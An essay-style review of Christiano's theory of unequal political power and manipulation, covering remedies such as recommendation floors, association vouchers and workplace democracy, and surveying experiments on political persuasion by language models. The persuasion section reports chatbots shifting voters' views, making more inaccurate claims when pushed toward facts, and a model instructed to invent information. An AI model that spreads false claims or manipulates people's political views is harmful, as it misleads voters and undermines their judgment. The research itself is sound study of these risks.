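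Brown's remedy is a "recommendation floor", a minimum number of times that a platform must show each verified user's political posts. In a hypothetical example, a typical user's political posts get fewer than 500 views a week in total. The platform would guarantee 500 views for each of up to 10 posts, or up to 5,000 views a week, and would show the posts to people likely to be interested. A post in Japanese about bike lanes in Tokyo would go to Tokyo residents who like cycling or follow local politics. Brown prefers this to a ceiling on popular posts, which might limit the spread of a video of police brutality. One drawback of giving disadvantaged groups extra reach is that platforms would need to know people's identities.

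The floor is more demanding than it looks, because every view takes up another user's attention. If all users made full use of the guarantee, each would have to see an average of 5,000 guaranteed posts a week, or more than 700 a day. If only 2 per cent did, each user would see an average of 100 a week. Brown says that people who aren't interested can scroll past, which is reasonable for 100 posts a week but not for 5,000. The scheme therefore works best if few people use it, although Brown hopes it will draw more people into political discussion.

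A floor would also do little to help people understand politics. The dishwasher could get 500 people to see his post about the payroll tax and still be wrong about who has to pay it. But the two remedies are compatible, and Brown accepts that states could also offer free education in digital skills.

### Paying for other voices

Christiano would rather spread the ability to pay more evenly. He wants stronger unions and other associations of working people, which could answer the messages that wealthy groups finance, and he suggests more legal protection for people trying to organise a union. He also mentions vouchers that citizens could spend only on associations that represent their interests, citing Bruce Ackerman and Ian Ayres's book *Voting with Dollars*. If a country gave each of 50 million adults a €20 voucher, associations could receive up to €1 billion, and a dishwasher would control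 as much of that money as a banker. The banker could still add private money, so vouchers would reduce the inequality but not remove it.

A well-funded association could also manipulate people. Suppose a union sends care workers targeted videos claiming that a party will abolish their pensions, knowing that the party has no such plan. This would be manipulation by Christiano's definition if the workers, thinking clearly, would reach a conclusion that the union doesn't want. Such conflicts between leaders and members are less likely if the members elect the leaders, but people outside the union can't vote them out. Two well-funded sides may expose each other's false claims, or they may frighten the same voters in turn. In the second case, power would be more equal between the organised groups, but voters would be no better at judging what either side tells them.

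Christiano's 2019 article gives evidence that unions seem to make politicians more responsive to workers mainly through voting rather than campaign funding. This is some reason to value unions more for what their members learn than for the advertising they could buy. Unions can also communicate without targeting. The EU exempts associations' newsletters to their members and subscribers from its targeting rules, as long as the sender doesn't use personal data to select who gets which message.

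### A right to a say at work

Christiano focuses mostly on strengthening citizens' own abilities. He calls better schools in poor neighbourhoods an obvious remedy, but he is more interested in the workplace. A dishwasher who learns nothing about politics at work because he only follows orders might learn more if he had a share in running the restaurant.

The 2019 article gives the fuller theory. Downs thought unequal power was unavoidable in a modern democracy, because a complex economy needs some jobs that teach people about law and politics and others that don't. Christiano replies that the division of labour is a product of politics, so politics can change it. His "complementarity hypothesis" is that a well-functioning democracy and fairness in economic life support each other. Workers could have a say through a union, through representation in management (which German law requires in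 firms with more than 2,000 workers), or by owning and partly controlling the firm.

Christiano expects that workers would have to learn about the laws and policies that affect their firm to use their say in it, and that they would pass some of this on to colleagues and relatives. Members of a large union would not need to work everything out for themselves, because the union has experts who gear their advice to members' interests. Arguing over decisions at work would also be good practice for political debate. The political theorist Carole Pateman argued in 1970 that taking part in decisions at work gives workers a greater sense that they can make a difference, but Christiano is more concerned with what they know.

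Downs's problem could return inside a union, however. A worker in a workshop of 20 people has a good reason to study the accounts because one vote matters, but one vote matters very little in a union with a million members. Since only a large union is likely to have many experts, the same organisation may not offer both expert help and a good reason for members to inform themselves.

Christiano goes further and argues that people have a positive right to take part in running their workplaces, either directly or through a union. He reasons that the interests behind their right to an equal say in politics also give them a right to the knowledge and skills that make their participation effective. Work is their most important commitment after their families. If they learn nothing about politics there, they may never find out what they are missing, so it would be unfair to leave the matter to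 them. The union or workplace has to be "genuinely democratic", because workers who merely follow their leaders have no more reason to learn than workers who follow their boss.

The argument for a right to a say at work applies to every citizen, because everyone has an interest in being able to take part effectively. But the right does nothing directly for pensioners, unemployed people or parents at home with small children, who would benefit only from what friends and relatives told them.

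### Wonnell's reply and Christiano's worries

Christopher Wonnell replied to Christiano's 2019 article in the same issue of the *San Diego Law Review*. In *Reply to “Democracy, Participation, and Information”*, Wonnell (2019) finds two purposes in the article. One is to defend democracy against the charge that rationally ignorant citizens make it unworkable, and the other is to improve democracy by changing the economy so that workers get more of the information they need as voters. These purposes are in some tension, because the better voters already manage with help from parties and friends, the less reason there is to reorganise firms to inform them. Christiano avoids a contradiction by claiming that democracy already works for ordinary and poor people, but not very equally. Even so, one could accept his defence of democracy and think his remedy too drastic.

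Christiano discusses three worries about his own proposal. The first is that a democracy should be impartial between its citizens' values, whereas his proposal singles out economic knowledge for special support. He answers that employees would remain free to hold different views, that the organisation of economic life already matters to the vast majority of people, and that questions of religion, morality and education would not disappear. He adds that understanding the economy better should help people think about other issues. This is a fair answer to the charge of favouring one subject, but it is less effective against the charge of favouring one side, since parties that unions usually oppose are unlikely to see stronger unions as a neutral way of educating voters.

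Christiano also considers whether unions declined, and other forms of worker participation failed to spread, because they are inefficient. He attributes the decline mainly to political decisions and says it did little to make American markets more efficient. Northern Europe, and the United States before 1975, combined powerful unions with successful economies. These examples show that the two can coexist, though not that giving workers a say has no drawbacks. Christiano acknowledges that he has no conclusive proof that his proposal would improve citizens' participation, and he leaves that question to social science.

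### Whether schools or the media could do it instead

If people have a right to political knowledge and skills, it doesn't follow that they must get them at work. Schools reach nearly everyone, including people who will later be unemployed or stay at home, and most countries already accept a duty to provide schooling. Schools could also be improved without changing who owns or manages firms.

But a school reform that began with today's six-year-olds would take more than forty years to reach voters aged 50. Schools also can't teach people about laws that nobody has proposed yet. And children, as Christiano notes, often learn in order to get good grades and please their elders, an incentive that disappears when they leave school. Workers who have to vote on next year's shifts or investments have a reason to keep learning.

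Media reform would reach adults sooner than school reform. Good public broadcasting or a free local newspaper would make reliable information easier to get, but people would still have to choose it over everything else on their phones, and those with the least free information have the least reason to do so. Schools could make people more likely to choose it, so the two reforms together might achieve a good deal.

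This argument for giving workers a say is therefore only as strong as the claim that schools and the media would leave too large a gap. In other articles, Christiano defends workers' power in the economy without relying on that claim. He argues that markets, like politics, should give people equal power. If that is correct, the dishwasher should have a say in the restaurant even if he already knows as much about politics as its owner.

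## What experiments, field studies and surveys show

Christiano's argument depends partly on whether targeted messages can change people's political views, whether less informed citizens are easier to influence than others, and whether unions teach their members something about politics. Since the paper came out, researchers have run large experiments on political persuasion, many of them with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

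### How far a message can move people

In a typical experiment, people rate how strongly they agree with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100. Some of them then talk to a chatbot that argues for one side, while a control group does not, and everyone rates the statement again. Researchers assign people to the groups at random, so a clear difference between the groups afterwards is an effect of the conversation.

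In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report three experiments run in Britain between December 2024 and May 2025. The experiments involved 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. People who read a 200-word message by OpenAI's model GPT-4o ended up 6.1 points closer to the position it argued for than the control group did. Those who had a conversation with the same model ended up about 9 points closer. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the conversation's effect remained.

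The models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to supply facts and evidence. This moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 with the instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to a person's moral values worked less well than that general instruction. But the models also made more errors when they focused on facts. An AI fact-checker rated only 62 per cent of the claims by one version of GPT-4o as accurate when it focused on facts, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The errors don't seem to be what persuaded people, because a model told to invent information made more false claims without becoming significantly more persuasive.

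These results fit Christiano's worry about weak information better than his worry about emotional messages. However, much of the information was sound, and none of the instructions focused on fear or anger.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, studied candidates instead of issues. In the United States, Canada and Poland, they randomly assigned people to talk with a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates in a national election. On a 100-point scale of preference between the candidates, the two groups ended up 2.9 points apart in the United States, 10.0 in Canada and 9.9 in Poland. Since the chatbots supported opposing candidates, the effect of one of them compared with no conversation is presumably about half as large. Here too, the chatbots were less persuasive when they had to avoid facts, which shrank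 the gap by 5.9 points in Canada and 7.7 in Poland.

Even so, Lin and colleagues describe these effects as larger than those of typical video advertisements. AI-written messages can also persuade people without a conversation. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, with 4,829 participants, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) found that these messages changed attitudes even on polarized subjects such as an assault weapons ban.

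All these people were taking part in a study, which makes them more attentive than someone scrolling through a phone. In the election experiments, they also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-filled political conversations with a chatbot in ordinary life. An opinion given a few minutes after a one-sided conversation may also differ from a later vote, because the person hasn't yet heard the other side's reply.

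There is some evidence on behaviour, however. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. Giving to a children's charity is not much like changing one's vote, but it does cost the donor money.

### What tailoring adds

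The effects above are those of the message as a whole. Christiano's worry about microtargeting is partly about a separate effect, which is how much tailoring a message to its recipient adds.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured the effect of tailoring by giving some of the models information about the person they were talking to. The simplest version used the person's initial opinion and the reasons for it. Others used details such as age, education and party to train the model or to select its replies. Tailoring added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5. The 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, ran from 0.22 to 0.64, so the extra effect is very probably real, but it is only about a twentieth of the total. Earlier experiments on political microtargeting, including those of Tappin and co-authors in 2023, also found limited effects or none.

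Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, found a much larger effect. They had 900 people debate online against another person or GPT-4, and gave some of the opponents basic facts about the participant they faced, such as age, education and politics. The odds that participants would agree more with their opponent were 81 per cent higher against GPT-4 with these facts than against a human without them. If the chance were one in three against the human, it would be nearly one in two against GPT-4. When GPT-4 lacked the facts, the odds were only 22 per cent higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

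The study had only 150 debates of each main type, and the confidence interval for the 81 per cent figure runs from 26 to 161 per cent, so the true effect could be fairly modest. The instructions also limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at a time, so it couldn't win by listing many facts. Choosing the right argument may matter more when there is room for only one. If so, tailoring might do more for short advertisements than for long conversations, but this is speculative.

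Other results are mixed. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. When Lin and colleagues removed tailoring from some of the Polish conversations, the gap between the two groups shrank by 1.6 points, but the data would also fit a reduction of 6 points or an increase of nearly 3. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), tailored appeals for donations raised more than generic ones in one of two studies. Appeals written for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones, so a campaign with poor data may do better with generic appeals.

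Campaigns can also benefit from targeting without making a message more persuasive. They can send the same message only to voters in close districts, or remind only their own supporters to vote, as the head of Facebook does in Zittrain's imagined case. These experiments can't measure such gains, because the researchers decided who got the messages and weren't trying to win an election.

The effect of hypernudging is also hard to isolate. A chatbot that responds to each objection constantly adjusts its message, and in the British experiments conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than written messages. Some of that advantage may come from the adjustment, but conversations also last longer and contain more information.

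### Whether less informed people are easier to persuade

Christiano's argument depends most on this premise, which has the least direct support. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used people's education and political knowledge for tailoring, but don't report effects separately by level of either. Lin and colleagues included education, income and political interest in an exploratory analysis of who responded most. The most important predictor was trust in AI in Canada and age in Poland, with older people responding less.

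The closest thing to a test of Christiano's hypothesis comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, who compared AI with human persuaders in Britain. AI moved people 7.0 points more than the humans did among those who knew less about the issue, and 5.4 points more among those who knew more. This fits the hypothesis but doesn't confirm it, because the figures measure AI's advantage over humans rather than its total effect. If the humans had moved the less informed by 6 points and the better informed by 8, AI would have moved them by 13.0 and 13.4 points, and knowledge would have made almost no difference to AI's effect.

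*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) examines a narrower question, whether people resist a chatbot more when they think it is biased against their party. The results did not depend on how much participants said they knew about the topic. This is only weak evidence against Christiano, because he thinks people who know little often fail to notice what they are missing, and such people may overrate their own knowledge.

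Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues describe two findings from research on persuasion by humans. Voters are easier to persuade with information about candidates they know less about, but new information generally moves people in its direction largely regardless of their demographics or starting beliefs. They cite, among other works, a 2020 article by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, who concluded from 59 experiments that political advertisements have small effects whoever receives them. These findings are compatible if knowledge of the particular candidate or issue protects people from persuasion and education in general does not. A restaurant owner might then resist a video about payroll tax but be as easy to sway as her dishwasher on an obscure candidate for judge.

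People who are easy to persuade aren't necessarily easy to manipulate. Someone who knows nothing about housing policy should change their views more than an expert when they hear good evidence, because they have more to learn. An experiment that measures only how much people change their views therefore doesn't show whether they learned something or were misled. A better test would show people either a sound or a misleading argument for the same policy and check whether less informed people are worse at telling the two apart.

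Knowing how a chatbot might try to persuade them does seem to protect people. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, showed some participants a few sentences explaining that people can instruct a chatbot to persuade and that it may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, such warnings cut the change in attitudes by about 48 per cent (interval 37 to 60 per cent). Also telling participants which side the chatbot would take made no significant difference.

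This gives some support to putting warnings on dubious material. It also challenges Christiano's preferred remedy, since a paragraph of text costs far less than reorganising a firm. But people read the warning just before the conversation, and its effect could fade with time or familiarity. Orchinik and Rand also say that researchers still need to find out how to make people more discerning instead of more sceptical in general. A citizen who distrusts every argument equally is harder to manipulate, but no better at working out which party would serve their aims.

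### What it costs to reach people

On social media, automated auctions help decide who sees a political advertisement and what the advertiser pays. For *The Cost of Reach* (2025), Votta, Dobber and colleagues worked with three Dutch parties to study these prices during the 2022 municipal elections. They placed 135 identical advertisements on the parties' Facebook and Instagram accounts, targeting nine audiences at the same time with the same daily budgets. One party paid 9 to 11 per cent less than the others per 1,000 users. Less educated people, women and people aged 18 to 24 cost more to reach.

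Christiano doesn't consider this kind of inequality. If less educated people cost more to reach, they may see fewer misleading advertisements but also fewer honest ones, including reminders that there is an election. The higher price is also a bigger obstacle for a small association than for a rich donor.

Votta, Kruschinski and colleagues, in *United in Diversity, Divided by Algorithms*, repeated the exercise with 30 parties in eight countries during the 2024 European election. Within a country, some parties paid up to 27 per cent more or less than others for the same advertisement, though the average difference was only 4 per cent. Accounts that had spent more on advertising tended to pay higher prices. If that holds generally, the auction slightly reduces the advantage of having more money to spend.

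These studies compare prices fairly because the advertisements were the same. They don't show whether the advertisements changed how anybody thought or voted. Their results may no longer apply to the EU, where Meta has since stopped selling political advertising.

Christiano mentions Cambridge Analytica only to show that targeting services are expensive, although public debate has often treated the company as proof of the power of targeting. A high fee shows what clients hoped to get, but it is little evidence that the service works. Later experiments found that tailoring had a small extra effect, which is a reason to be wary of the company's claims about its influence, such as Alexander Nix's figures for Trinidad.

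Expert persuasion may be getting cheaper. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that AI moved people 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters included four world champions and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues paired a small, freely available model with a second one that picked the most persuasive of the first model's possible replies. The combination was at least as persuasive as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and a local union or a fraudster could afford something similar.

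The choice of model still matters. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most persuasive, followed by GPT-5 and Gemini 3, with Grok 4 last. But a small campaign could have used any of these models, so the differences between them don't give richer campaigns an advantage. Money probably matters more for getting people's attention. A union may have an excellent chatbot but be unable to pay for the advertisements that would lead people to it.

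### Unions and what their members know

Christiano says his proposal to give workers more power has "substantial empirical backing". He cites Kim and Margalit (2017) and Macdonald (2019) for the finding that union members are significantly better informed about economic and workplace issues than other people in the same jobs. He also cites Becher and Stegmueller (2020) for the finding that politicians usually respond more to wealthier people, but not in districts where many workers belong to unions. He doesn't say how large these differences are.

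The comparison is between people in the same jobs, so the difference between members and non-members can't simply reflect teachers joining unions more often than dishwashers do. But the comparison doesn't show that joining a union makes people better informed, since a dishwasher who already follows the news may be more likely to join than a coworker who doesn't.

Christiano gives a partial answer, though he does not present it as one. He cites Richard Freeman's 2007 book for the claim that a great majority of American workers would like to belong to a union, and he blames a hostile political environment for why most do not. If he is right, membership depends less on a worker's own interests and more on whether there is a union to join. But selection could still occur between workplaces, because politically active workers may be more successful at organising a union. Stronger evidence would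 come from following the same workers before and after a union arrives, or from comparing workplaces where a vote to unionise narrowly succeeded with those where it narrowly failed.

Even if unions do increase their members' knowledge, it would still be unclear what members learn. A worker may know that the union opposes a trade deal without being able to explain why. Knowing the union's position can still be useful, but it does not amount to being able to judge conflicting messages, as Christiano hopes workers will learn to do. It also does not protect members when the union itself misleads them.

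The evidence on politicians' behaviour also doesn't show that unions teach their members anything, because unions may make representatives more attentive mainly by getting members to vote. Christiano's proposal assumes that internal democracy explains the differences between members and non-members, but comparing the two groups doesn't show that it does. His case for worker participation in managing firms needs separate evidence, because sitting on a company board is very different from paying union dues.

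### Where the evidence agrees and clashes

Facts persuaded people in both the British experiments and the election experiments, which is a difficulty for the model of two classes of citizen. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims in an average conversation, and conversations in these experiments lasted about nine minutes. The restaurant owner may recognise a few false claims about payroll tax, but neither she nor her dishwasher can check 25 claims in nine minutes. Better-informed citizens may therefore have less of an advantage against this kind of message than Christiano supposes.

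Much of the gap between the large effects of chatbots and the small effects of advertisements probably comes from attention, since a person who has agreed to a conversation takes in far more than someone who scrolls past a video. Attention also affects who is most at risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 per cent of less informed citizens listen to a campaign's messages and move by 10 points, while 50 per cent of better-informed citizens listen and move by 6. The average shift is then 2 points among the less informed and 3 among the better informed, although the less informed are easier to persuade once they are listening. The higher price of reaching less educated people makes this pattern plausible, but an experiment that pays everyone to listen would not show it.

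Research on unions and research on persuasion hardly overlap. Union members may know more about the economy, and knowledge may help people resist misleading messages, but none of the persuasion experiments described here compares members with non-members. Researchers could make this comparison fairly easily by recruiting union and non-union workers in the same jobs and showing them both sound and misleading messages. If Christiano's argument is right, the union members should be better at telling the two apart.
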